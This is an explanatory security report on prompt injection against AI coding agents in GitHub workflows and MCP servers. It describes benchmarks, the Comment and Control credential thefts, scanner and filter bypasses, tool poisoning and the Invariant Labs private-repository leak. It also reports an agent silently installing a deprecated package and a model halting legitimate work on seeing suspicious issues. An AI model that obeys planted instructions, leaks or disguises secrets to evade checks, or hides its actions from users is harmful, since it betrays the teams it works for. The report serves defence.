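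A field test shows that agents inside companies act on text from the web. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which is meant to help language models use the site. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes how researchers examined 8,265 of these files and found that those on 120 sites pointed, presumably by mistake, to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The programs that installed the packages included the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes. The test shows that an attacker could reach large companies by registering a name, but it gives no success rate because nobody knows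 how many agents read the files without installing anything.

### Tests built to succeed

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) turned six ordinary issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious versions and tested each one on six combinations of coding agent and model. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* records 2,776 unsafe actions, or 66.5% of the 4,176 runs. A widely repeated figure of 79% applies only to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop coding agent. A blog post on *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) gives rates of 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code.

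The benchmark is less varied than its number of runs suggests. Changing an instruction's language, position or capitalisation made no difference to the outcome. Five of the six ways of delivering it, including a PDF attachment and a source-code comment, had the same success rate, 72.2%. This suggests that many of the 696 versions behaved like copies of a few attacks, and that another set of six issues could give a noticeably different total.

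Attacks through README files can also succeed at high rates. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test with 500 README files, in which researchers added a setup step that sent private data to an outside server. Agents carried out the step in up to 85% of cases. Direct commands worked about 84% of the time, and suggestions worked less often. Fifteen people reviewed some of the altered files and none identified the planted step, so human review is a poor safeguard here even when the text is visible.

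In a demonstration called Ghostcommit, the ASSET Research Group hid malicious instructions in an image. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), an AGENTS.md file pointed to the image, and the agent followed the instructions during a later task. A reviewer who read only the text of the change would have missed them. Malwarebytes describes the attack as a proof of concept, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it succeeds.

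Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, where a website can save a file without the user's approval. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that when the company tested the file, Codex followed its instructions in more than 90% of attempts if the user had previously worked in that folder, which made Codex treat the files there as trusted. Codex changed its own settings and then installed a package. For Claude Code, the company wrote a different file, with instructions to change a setting so that the agent's traffic would go through an attacker's server. Claude Code made the change about half the time.

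The researchers used different instructions for the two products and counted different actions as success, so the two figures do not show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to attack. The attack on Codex failed when they reduced it to a short request. They do not report how many attempts they made. Each figure shows that one product followed one carefully prepared file often enough for an attacker to rely on it.

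### Why the rates range from 0% to over 90%

A surprising amount of the difference in success rates comes from the user's task. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) planted instructions in repositories and varied what the user asked the agent to do. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when each request used the study's standard wording. Each percentage comes from a few dozen runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

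| User's request | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment | 31.0% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 45.0% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Add a feature | 10.0% | 17.5% | 5.6% | 2.6% |

With Codex and GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded ten times as often when the user asked for a test run as when the user asked for a bug fix. Running tests or preparing a machine normally involves running the project's commands, so a planted command fits the task. The nightly job runs the tests after every update, so it falls in the table row with the highest attack success rate. The user's phrasing also matters. When the user asked the same agent and model to prepare the environment, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time after a terse request and 37.5% after a vague one full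 of typos.

The same model can obey malicious instructions at very different rates in different harnesses. GPT-5.4 did so in 51.3% of test runs in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, another coding agent. A harness affects the result through its standing instructions, the tools it offers and the way it presents a file to the model. *IssueTrojanBench* nevertheless attributes almost all rejections to the models, and the blog post on the paper reports that the agents' own sandboxes and approval rules blocked none of the malicious actions. These findings are compatible because a harness can change how readily its model refuses even if its enforced limits block nothing. A product's name alone is therefore a poor guide to risk, and a team that changes harness should test again even if it keeps the model.

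Benchmarks also differ in the harmful actions they test. In IssueTrojanBench, instructions to install an attacker's package succeeded in 96.6% of runs, and instructions to exhaust the computer's resources succeeded in 24.9%. Installing packages is routine in programming, while a script that starts thousands of processes looks suspicious in almost any project. So a benchmark's average success rate depends heavily on how many of its attacks resemble normal work.

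The studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Nakibly and Babo counted requests for fake tools, and Singh and colleagues counted actions that agents carried out. Both count a model that returns no answer as resistant, even though its owner gets no work from it. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, avoids this by scoring resistance, completion of the task and detection of the attack separately. A warning is useful to a developer at the keyboard, but in a nightly job it helps only if something stops the run or somebody reads the log before merging the change.

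Finally, researchers usually put more work into an attack than the people who left the 43 texts on GitHub. Researchers can run the agent repeatedly and choose an instruction that suits the task, while many of the GitHub texts are crude and aren't disguised as part of the task. This probably explains much of the gap between the replay and the tests, although the replay also used newer models.

### Whether a resistant model is enough

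Teams could reasonably conclude that the problem is shrinking. The attacks that strangers have actually posted failed against four current models. Stronger models refuse more often than weaker ones, and nearly all the protection Singh and colleagues observed came from the model refusing. On this view, choosing a better model is the easiest improvement a team can make, and the remaining risk may be smaller than that of an ordinary malicious dependency.

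A weakness of all these results is that the attacks were written before the defence, or without regard to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. In its automated attacks, a program proposes many versions of an instruction, scores how close each comes to succeeding, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The adaptive attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

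Two of the defences resemble what harnesses do now. One marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted instructions, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a contest to break defences by hand, over 500 people found 265 successful attacks on boundary marking and 178 on repeating the request.

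Attackers in the study had large amounts of computing power and could see how the target responded. A stranger attacking a live project has fewer chances, since every failed attempt may leave a public issue that a maintainer can notice. But the stranger can practise in private, because workflow files in public repositories are visible to everyone and anyone can pay for access to the same commercial models. The attackers who named their targets' internal tools had already done the first part of this preparation. *Trojan Horse* (2026) automates more of it by building poisoned copies of real projects and pairing them with tasks from each project's history. The AI Now Institute has built a working exploit against Claude Code and Codex CLI with newer models than Singh and colleagues used, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

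A persistent attacker can have good odds even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that rejects one text will often reject similar ones. Adaptive attackers get around this by changing the text until they find a version that works, which they may then need to post only once.

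Newer models also aren't better at every task. In *Beyond the Payload*, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 at two of the four tasks in the table and worse at the other two, with too few runs to be sure of either. Models' resistance may depend more on recognising that an instruction is harmful than on recognising where it came from. In an informal test described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a mathematics quiz with an extra problem that was invisible on the page. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Solving it was harmless, so they had little reason to refuse. But many damaging actions in a repository also look harmless, such as installing a package with a plausible name.

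The evidence supports choosing a resistant model, especially over the small models teams are tempted to use for triage, but it does not support giving that model credentials on the assumption that it will never be fooled. No one has shown that a current model withstands a determined attacker who can adapt, and models got their best results against attacks whose writers mostly didn't try very hard. An occasional failure may be acceptable for an agent that can only suggest labels. But the nightly job holds a token that can publish packages to other people, so one successful attack could do far more harm than a year of correct refusals prevents.

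A model that resists prompt injection can still help an attacker by refusing to work. If it stops whenever it sees a suspicious issue, as Opus did in half of the raw replays, anyone with a GitHub account may be able to stop the nightly updates by posting one. Known security holes in the project's dependencies would then stay open until somebody noticed that the pull requests had stopped.

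## How do credentials leak from an agent's run?

An attacker who steers an agent can misuse its authority only while the run lasts, and only through the tools the harness offers. Neither limit applies once the attacker has a copy of a credential, because services usually accept a credential from any machine. To steal one, the attacker has to get the agent to read it and then put it somewhere an outsider can see.

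### Where a job keeps its secrets

Most secrets reach a job as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. By default, a program passes a copy to every program it launches. The harness needs the model API key to call the model, so teams commonly put the key in the harness's environment. If the harness opens a shell without removing the key, every command the agent runs there receives it. Microsoft (2026) lists other secrets a runner may hold, including cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services. GitHub clears secrets that the workflow doesn't refer to from the runner's memory, but warns that a determined attacker can harvest the job's token and every secret the workflow does refer to.

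Removing a key from the shell's environment variables doesn't remove it from other programs. The harness that started the shell still has the key, and an MCP server that the harness started earlier may have it too. These programs normally run under the same user account, and Linux generally lets a program read the environment of other programs under that account. So an agent with a shell can often read a key that isn't in the shell's own environment.

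Secrets are also stored on disk. GitHub's standard action for copying a repository onto the runner saves the job's token there by default, so that later Git commands can log in. In November 2026, the security company Aikido found a script of about 1,500 lines for stealing secrets from other places. According to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian news report, the script collected SSH keys, cloud settings, environment files, terminal history and the configuration of AI tools, and searched the memory of running processes.

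Coding agents can save credentials in a project's files. When a developer permanently approves a command in Claude Code, the harness saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project's folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file. A private repository can contain the same file, and if a job copies that repository, the agent can read any secrets in it.

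A secret deleted from a repository remains in its Git history. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, hid nine credentials in a simulated repository's configuration files, past commits and side branches. They then ran an AI agent built for security testing on the repository. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine using ordinary Git and search commands, though the model declined to use them. One was a key that a developer had removed in the next commit. Even when a prompt asked only for an assessment of the repository's security, the agent began searching for secrets within 13 seconds.

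Self-hosted runners can expose more than GitHub's temporary ones. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns that self-hosted runners may keep credentials from earlier jobs and usually have access to internal networks. It advises against using them with public repositories.

### Four ways out

The most direct way for an agent to leak a credential is to run a command that sends it to an attacker's server in a web request. An egress allowlist can block this. The other three common ways go through GitHub, which the allowlist usually has to permit because the job needs to reach it.

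The agent can post the secret in a comment, push it in a committed file, or print it to the job's log, which few maintainers read. If the repository is public, outsiders can read both the comments and the log. Microsoft points out that an attacker can choose which of these routes to use in advance, because a public repository's workflow file shows which tools the agent has and whether its full output goes to the log.

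GitHub's runner redacts logs by searching for exact copies and common encodings of the secrets that the current job uses. GitHub says this isn't guaranteed to work because there are many other ways to transform a secret. A key that the agent finds in an old commit was never registered as a secret, so the runner doesn't redact it.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), which describes attacks on three widely used agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked with him on the second and third. The title is a pun on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct hijacked machines. These attacks needed no such server because the attacker could send instructions and receive the stolen secrets through GitHub.

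Claude Code Security Review is an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security flaws. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools, and let Claude inherit every environment variable. The model's own judgement was the only safeguard. Guan wrote a title containing instructions to run commands and report the output. The agent ran them and listed the Anthropic API key and the job's token as a security finding, which the action posted as a comment on the pull request. The output also appeared in the log.

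Gemini CLI Action runs Google's coding agent on issues, and its prompt included each issue's title, body and comments. The researchers added comments that imitated a trusted section of the prompt and gave permission to share keys. The agent then posted its Gemini API key in a public comment. The safety instructions that failed to prevent this were text in the same input as the forged section.

GitHub Copilot Agent works on issues that a user assigns to it and opens pull requests. Besides relying on the model's training and prompt, GitHub protected the agent by removing secrets from the shell's environment, scanning each commit for secrets before pushing it, and using a firewall that allowed only listed destinations. The researchers' issue visibly asked for debugging and contained further instructions in a hidden HTML comment. Once a user assigned the issue to the agent, it read the environments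 of other running programs, encoded the result, and committed it to a pull request as a file.

Each protection failed for a different reason. The filter covered only the shell, so the harness and the MCP server still had the original variables. The scanner searched for the characters at the start of GitHub tokens, which the encoding had disguised. The firewall allowed github.com because the agent has to push its work there. Guan decoded the file and found four credentials from the MCP server's process, including the job's token and a token for Copilot's service.

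Guan's demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but he gives no success rates. All three vendors accepted the reports and paid for them.

| Product | Bounty | How the vendor rated the problem | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, at 9.4 out of 10 (raised from 9.3) | Blocked one command that lists running programs, and added a warning to the documentation |
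| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted as a valid report | Added more safety instructions to the prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | A "previously identified architectural limitation" | Announced no specific fix, but said it was exploring further restrictions |

Anthropic received the first report in October 2025. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), the company asked whether the technique could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. GitHub closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but reopened it after Guan used the product's code to show that the filter was supposed to prevent this.

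When Guan published, none of the three had issued a public advisory or a CVE, the standard identifier for a known security flaw. Vulnerability scanners can't flag a flaw without a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Some teams pin an action to one version, and Guan told Lyons that he knew of users still on a vulnerable one. These users may find no evidence of an attack, because the attacker can afterwards rename the pull request, close it and delete the agent's comment.

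The Next Web acknowledges that prompt injection fits the CVE system poorly, since it comes from how models behave and has only partial fixes. That is a weak excuse in these three cases, because an action that starts an agent with every tool and every variable has an ordinary configuration flaw, and an advisory could have named the affected versions.

The fixes left most of the problem in place. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different instructions, though he hadn't tried a full bypass of Anthropic's fix (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). In his post, he writes that blocking one command achieves little when others reveal the same information, and recommends an allowlist of the few tools a reviewer needs. Claude Code Action, a related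 Anthropic product, went through several rounds of patches, but a researcher at Novee Security could still recover secrets afterward, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026).

### Why issues get secrets and forks don't

The event that starts the workflow determines whether a stranger can attack Claude Code Security Review. Anthropic's sample workflow uses the ordinary pull-request trigger. With that trigger, GitHub withholds the API key from pull requests that come from forks, so the agent can't call the model. The attack then works only if the attacker can push a branch to the repository itself or the team has chosen to give secrets to outsiders' pull requests. Guan acknowledges this condition and says that some repositories meet it.

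A read-only token can't label or comment on a pull request, so GitHub (2021) added a second trigger, pull_request_target, for workflows that need to. A workflow started this way can use the repository's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. Spectral's *Ensure not using pull_request_target event* adds that the workflow's token can write to the repository unless the workflow sets narrower permissions, and recommends removing the trigger.

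*Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a guide for reviewing workflows, compares the triggers. Its token column assumes that nobody has restricted the token.

| What starts the workflow | Who can cause it | Job token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request from a branch of the same repository | Collaborators | Read and write | Available |
| Pull request from a fork, ordinary trigger | Anyone | Read only | Withheld |
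| Pull request from a fork, pull_request_target | Anyone | Read and write | Available |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | Read and write | Available |

The last row makes sense for conventional automation, even though it looks like an oversight. An ordinary pull-request workflow may run the code in the pull request, so GitHub takes the secrets away first. An issue contains only text, and GitHub runs a comment-triggered workflow only if its file is on the default branch, where a stranger can't edit it. If the workflow is a script that adds a label to each new issue, the stranger's text can't change what the script does.

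GitHub's restrictions on forks protect secrets from code that strangers wrote, but not from text they wrote. An agent that reads an issue chooses its next command partly based on that text, so the text can have the same effect as altered code. The nightly job has the same gap because the restrictions never apply to scheduled runs.

Anthropic now says that its review action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommends a repository setting that makes workflows wait for a maintainer's approval when an outsider opens a pull request. This helps if the maintainer can recognise the attack. In the Copilot attack, a person also had to act before the agent started, but saw only a harmless request.

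### What each credential is worth to a thief

| Credential | What a thief can do with it | How long it works | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Use the model at the team's expense | Until somebody revokes it or it expires | A spending limit, and alerts about unfamiliar use |
| Job token (GITHUB_TOKEN) | Whatever the workflow permits, in one repository | Until the job ends | Narrow permissions in the workflow file |
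| Long-lived personal token | Act as its owner wherever the token reaches | Until somebody revokes it or it expires | Named repositories, few permissions and an early expiry date |
| Package-publishing token | Release software under the project's name | Until somebody revokes it or it expires, though users keep what they installed | A token for a single package, held by a separate job |

How a credential leaks matters most for the job token, because that token expires when the run ends. If an action posts the agent's findings as its last step, a job token in that comment stops working almost as soon as an attacker can read it, while an API key in the same comment does not expire with the run. If the agent sends the job token out by web request in the middle of a run, the attacker can use it for the rest of the run. That may be only minutes, but a program can push a commit in seconds, and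 the commit remains after the token expires.

In the campaign where Aikido found the thieves' script, the attackers had stolen long-lived GitHub tokens belonging to 4,833 accounts. They first tested what the tokens could do by opening 61,879 pull requests that each added a small file of notes. Between November 10 and 12, 2026, they put malicious commits in 8,093 repositories. In 7,309 of these, they altered an existing automated workflow so that the project's own runner would collect the project's secrets and send them out. One stolen token could therefore give the attackers every secret that a workflow in the repository could use.

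The attackers then removed their changes. In one documented case, the malicious file appeared at 14:01 and was gone by 14:05, so a team that checks only the current state of its repository would find nothing wrong. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* also reports malicious code in published versions of a PHP package and a Go module. Go tools download modules from their source repositories, directly or through a cache, so anyone with a token that can push to a Go project's repository can, in effect, publish new versions of the module.

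Cloud credentials can be worse still, because a thief may be able to use one to create another. GitHub supports OpenID Connect, which lets a workflow get a short-lived token directly from a cloud provider, so the team has no permanent key to store and a thief can take less from the runner. However, the thieves' script was written to use such access to create new, permanent keys in Amazon's cloud. In Microsoft's, it tried to add a login method that would survive a password change. A short lifetime therefore protects the team only if the token lacks permission to create other credentials.

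Revoking a credential after it leaks may be too slow, because a team may have very little time once somebody looks for it. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked application secret, logged in with it and began taking data from the victim's store of keys, all within five minutes. Help Net Security reports that when some of the agent's requests failed with a technical error, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. The five minutes are counted from the start of the agent's search, so they don't show how long the secret had been public.

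### Filters, scanners and an empty machine

The protections that failed in Copilot are sensible, and other vendors rely on them too. Anthropic's Claude Code Action could run shell commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed from their environment, and did so automatically when people without write access could start the workflow. Microsoft's researchers found that the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the harness's own process. Linux presents a process's environment as a file, so the agent could use this tool to read the API key that the sandbox hid from the shell.

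The key still had to get past two more checks. Claude would probably have refused to print an obvious credential, and GitHub's scanner recognises the format of Anthropic's keys. The researchers described the task as a compliance review and had the agent alter the key slightly before writing it out. The altered key got past both checks, and an attacker could easily restore the original. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it within a week, in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code, by blocking the file tool from several sensitive system files.

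Microsoft's researchers first gave an AI model a foothold on the runner and let it search for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the product's code and directing its work themselves. A less skilled attacker might well have given up, but anyone can get the code.

Filtering variables fails because it blocks only one route to a secret that other programs on the machine still need. The harness needs a key to call the model, so some process has to hold one, and the vendor has to find every tool and command that can read that process. Guan and Microsoft found different routes to the same kind of secret, in two companies' products, within weeks of each other, and blocking both wouldn't rule out others.

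Scanners that check an agent's output have a similar problem. They search for known formats, and an agent that can run code can rewrite a secret in any form. Even without an attacker, scanners miss secrets that have no standard format. Apiiro found that two popular scanners mostly missed passwords typed into ordinary commands, because such a password looks like any other word. Scanners are still worth running because they catch accidental leaks, which are common, but they are a poor defence against an attacker who can test a disguised secret on the same scanner beforehand.

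If a secret was never on the machine, the team doesn't have to predict how it might leak or be disguised. Keeping secrets off the machine is largely easy for the nightly job. The agent never publishes anything, so its registry token can be one that only downloads packages. A separate job can publish releases on a fresh machine where the agent has never run a command. That job shouldn't install or run files from the agent's branch while it holds the publishing token, because code in those files could read the token.

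Securing the MCP server's token is more urgent. In the nightly job, the server runs on the agent's runner, so its token is stored in the same kind of place as the four credentials Guan took. Besides narrowing the token's permissions, the team could run the server on another machine.

The model API key is the hardest credential to remove from a run because the agent can't work without it. A proxy on another machine can hold the key and add it to each request, so the runner never receives it. A team that can't set this up can still follow Microsoft's advice to use a different key for each workflow and watch for requests from unfamiliar addresses. If one key leaks, the team can revoke it without stopping its other workflows.

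Microsoft also recommends that, across a whole workflow, no agent combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. All three products in Guan's post did. The nightly job can't avoid untrusted input, so the rule would require it to give up one of the other two.

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent's credentials without stealing them, even if they are kept off the machine. Microsoft observed an attempt on a copy of a documentation project whose AI agent could search files, read them and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a feature request led the agent to propose a change that would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers. The agent used its own credentials, which the attacker never saw, through tools the project had given it for this kind of work.

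## What authority does an MCP server give the agent?

An agent gains authority whenever someone connects a tool to it, and MCP lets an operator add a server with a few lines of configuration. In the nightly job, those lines gave the agent an engineer's classic token, with which it can rewrite the organisation's code. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

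### From the tool list to the tool call

The host is the application that runs the model, which for a coding agent is the harness. Inside the host, a client handles the connection to an MCP server, and one host can run several clients. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, describe how a request passes between these parts. In the nightly job, it goes roughly like this:

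1. The harness starts a client, which connects to the server and asks for its list of tools.
2. The harness adds the list to the model's input, along with the lists from any other servers.
3. The model produces a tool call that names a tool, a repository and a file.
4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server asks GitHub for the file, using the engineer's token, and GitHub checks that the token permits this.
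6. The server returns the file's contents, and the harness adds them to the model's input.

The model supplies the repository's name in step 3, so it can ask for any repository the token covers without ever seeing the token.

Whose token the server uses in step 5 depends on how the team runs it. A local server runs on the same machine as the harness. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the protocol's current login rules, it should take its credentials from its environment, so it typically acts as whoever created the token. The harness reaches a remote server over the web, usually after a user has logged in and approved access. A server can also use its own powerful account for every caller. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that the protocol doesn't inherently identify to the server which user started a request. A server with a shared account could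 therefore become a confused deputy.

A local server also has access to the machine it runs on. Li and colleagues note that servers typically run there with little or no isolation, so a server's code can generally read the same files and start the same programs as the user who launched it, even if the agent never calls one of its tools.

### Hiding a tool leaves the token unchanged

A single token may give an MCP server access to twenty tools, including ones that write as well as read (tianpan.co, 2026). Hiding the write tools therefore doesn't change the token's permissions.

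GitHub (2026) lists the OAuth scope (a named permission) that each tool in its MCP server needs. The tools for listing a repository's branches and pushing files to it both need the "repo" scope. With a classic token, a team can't choose a scope that lets the agent list a private repository's branches but not push to it. For that, the team needs a fine-grained token, which has separate read and write permissions.

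Hiding a tool may also fail to block it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that a server may leave a tool off a user's list but still run it if the user calls it by name. An attacker who can send requests directly could therefore call a tool that isn't on their list.

According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, GitHub's MCP server checks a classic token's scopes when it starts and offers only the tools they permit. If the check fails, for example because of a network problem, the server offers every tool. The extra tools don't give the agent more authority, because GitHub still refuses any call the token doesn't permit.

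### Data can enter through one server and leave through another

Suppose the team adds a second MCP server, which posts a summary of each night's updates to a public forum. It has its own token, which doesn't give access to any code. But when the agent reads a private file through the GitHub server, the harness adds the file to the model's input, and the model can then copy it into a post. Each server receives a valid request with the right token, and neither has any record of what the other did.

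If an agent has *n* servers that can each read private data and send data out, it has *n*(*n* − 1) of these routes, where data enters through one server and leaves through another. Two servers give two routes, and five give twenty. Reviewing the servers one at a time would miss all of them, because each route depends on a pair.

Text from a compromised server can also steer the agent's calls to uncompromised servers, as Dhamsania (2026) explains in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. He cites a 78.3% attack success rate for an agent with five servers and attributes it to Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. However, his link leads to another company's blog, and he doesn't describe the attacks, the model or the number of attempts, so the figure is hard to interpret.

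A harness, or a gateway between the harness and the servers, can monitor both calls involved in such a leak. Researchers have built systems that check each call against the task at this point, but a harness that only checks whether the agent may use a tool would allow both.

### The GitHub case of May 2025

A single MCP server is enough to leak private data if it can read that data and write publicly. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed this with GitHub's official server, a demo account and Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. The account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game, and the server could access them all.

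1. The attacker posted an issue in the public repository, which anyone with a GitHub account could do.
2. The user asked the agent, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the attacker's issue, which contained instructions that directed it to the user's other repositories.
4. The agent read private repositories using the access the user had given the server.
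5. The agent opened a pull request in the public repository that included what it had found, where the attacker could read it.

The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw. GitHub correctly allowed every request, because the user had the right to read the private repositories and write to the public one. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

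The user could have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, although Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that carefully checking the agent's actions would avoid the problem. A nightly job has nobody to check its actions, so it effectively runs on "Always Allow".

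Invariant Labs reports one successful demonstration, with no success rate, and the model it used is now well over a year old. A current model might well refuse the same text, as the larger Claude models did with the attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed. But if a newer model complied, GitHub would allow the same five steps for any token with the same access.

A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak at step 4, whatever the model did. Invariant Labs recommends restricting agents to the repositories they need, but argues that token permissions are often too rigid. It proposes a rule, enforced by its own product, that lets an agent work with only one repository per session. This may suit a developer whose tasks change all day. The nightly job, however, needs to read files in two or three sibling repositories, so the rule would block legitimate work. A fine-grained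 token could be limited to exactly those repositories.

The rule also relies on comparing the owner and repository named in each call. GitHub's code-search tool takes a single query that can cover many repositories and has no separate owner or repository field, so the rule would need an extra check for searches. The rule can't check requests the agent makes from a shell.

### Instructions in a tool's description

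The tools in the Invariant Labs case were not malicious, but in tool poisoning the attacker puts instructions for the agent in a tool's description. The model needs the description to work out what the tool does, so the harness adds it to the model's input in step 2 of the lookup, before the agent has called any tool. A poisoned description can therefore steer the agent even if the agent never uses that tool. For example, the description of a supposed date converter could include instructions about how to use a different server's tools.

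Between July and October 2026, the security company OX Security searched for such text in 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills (packaged instructions for agents). Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious contained tool poisoning or prompt injection, and 16% ran code when installed or loaded. The article doesn't say how many servers were flagged, and percentages of flagged servers don't show how common poisoned servers are overall.

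An honest description can also change after a team approves it. Schneider notes that whoever operates a remote server can rewrite its descriptions at any time, or on a timer. A local server's description normally changes only when the user installs an update, which the user can inspect first, though few do. The operator of a local server can also change descriptions. For example, GitHub's server lets whoever runs it replace any tool's description through a configuration file or an environment variable.

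The protocol's latest revision helps clients notice changes to a server's tool list, but a malicious server can get around it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server must state how long a client can treat its tool list as fresh, and a client can ask for notices when the list changes, but a malicious server can omit them. A harness could protect the team better by saving the approved list and stopping the run if a later one differs. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends a registry that pins tool definitions in this way. The revision also says servers should return their tools in a consistent order, mainly so that clients can reuse saved copies, and this would make the lists easier to compare.

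Pinning a description doesn't prevent changes to the server's code. OX found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so nobody else could check what code was running. The operator of such a server could start copying every file that passes through it without changing the description.

OX also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. A team that checks only for changes would miss these servers because it would have approved the malicious version. But the figure probably understates how many turned malicious later, because OX watched for about four months, and a server that turned malicious before July would count as malicious from the start.

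### The code that servers run

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much access MCP servers' code uses. They collected 2,562 servers from MCP Market, an online directory, and used a program to search the source code for sensitive operations without running the code. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), and file operations in 613 (24%). Only 25 servers (1%) used memory operations they considered risky.

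These figures describe what the code can do, most of which may be legitimate. A server that fetches files from GitHub, for example, has to use the network. The search covered only each server's own code, not the packages it depends on, so the true figures are probably higher.

The researchers conclude that less popular servers use more dangerous operations, because servers with at most ten stars on GitHub account for 1,837 "API calls", more than all the others combined. But the totals in their popularity table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study, and the other columns add up to the numbers of servers given above. The table therefore seems to count servers, and most servers simply have few stars. Dividing its figures by the number of servers in each group gives a different result:

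| GitHub stars | Servers | Use the network | Use system operations | Use files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Popular MCP servers are more likely to start programs and use files, possibly because they have more features. A team can't assume a popular server needs less access to the machine.

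Sometimes the agent chooses the server. The security company Glow Labs examined transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have taken the name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old server. Glow looked only at these sessions, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

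The deprecated servers come from an Anthropic repository archived in May 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, they have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, although automated jobs can download the same package every time they run. Glow found four serious flaws in the servers. One, in a server for controlling a web browser, lets a prompt injection run any command on the machine, even if the developer approved only web browsing. Glow knows of no attack that has used this flaw, but the maintainers won't fix it.

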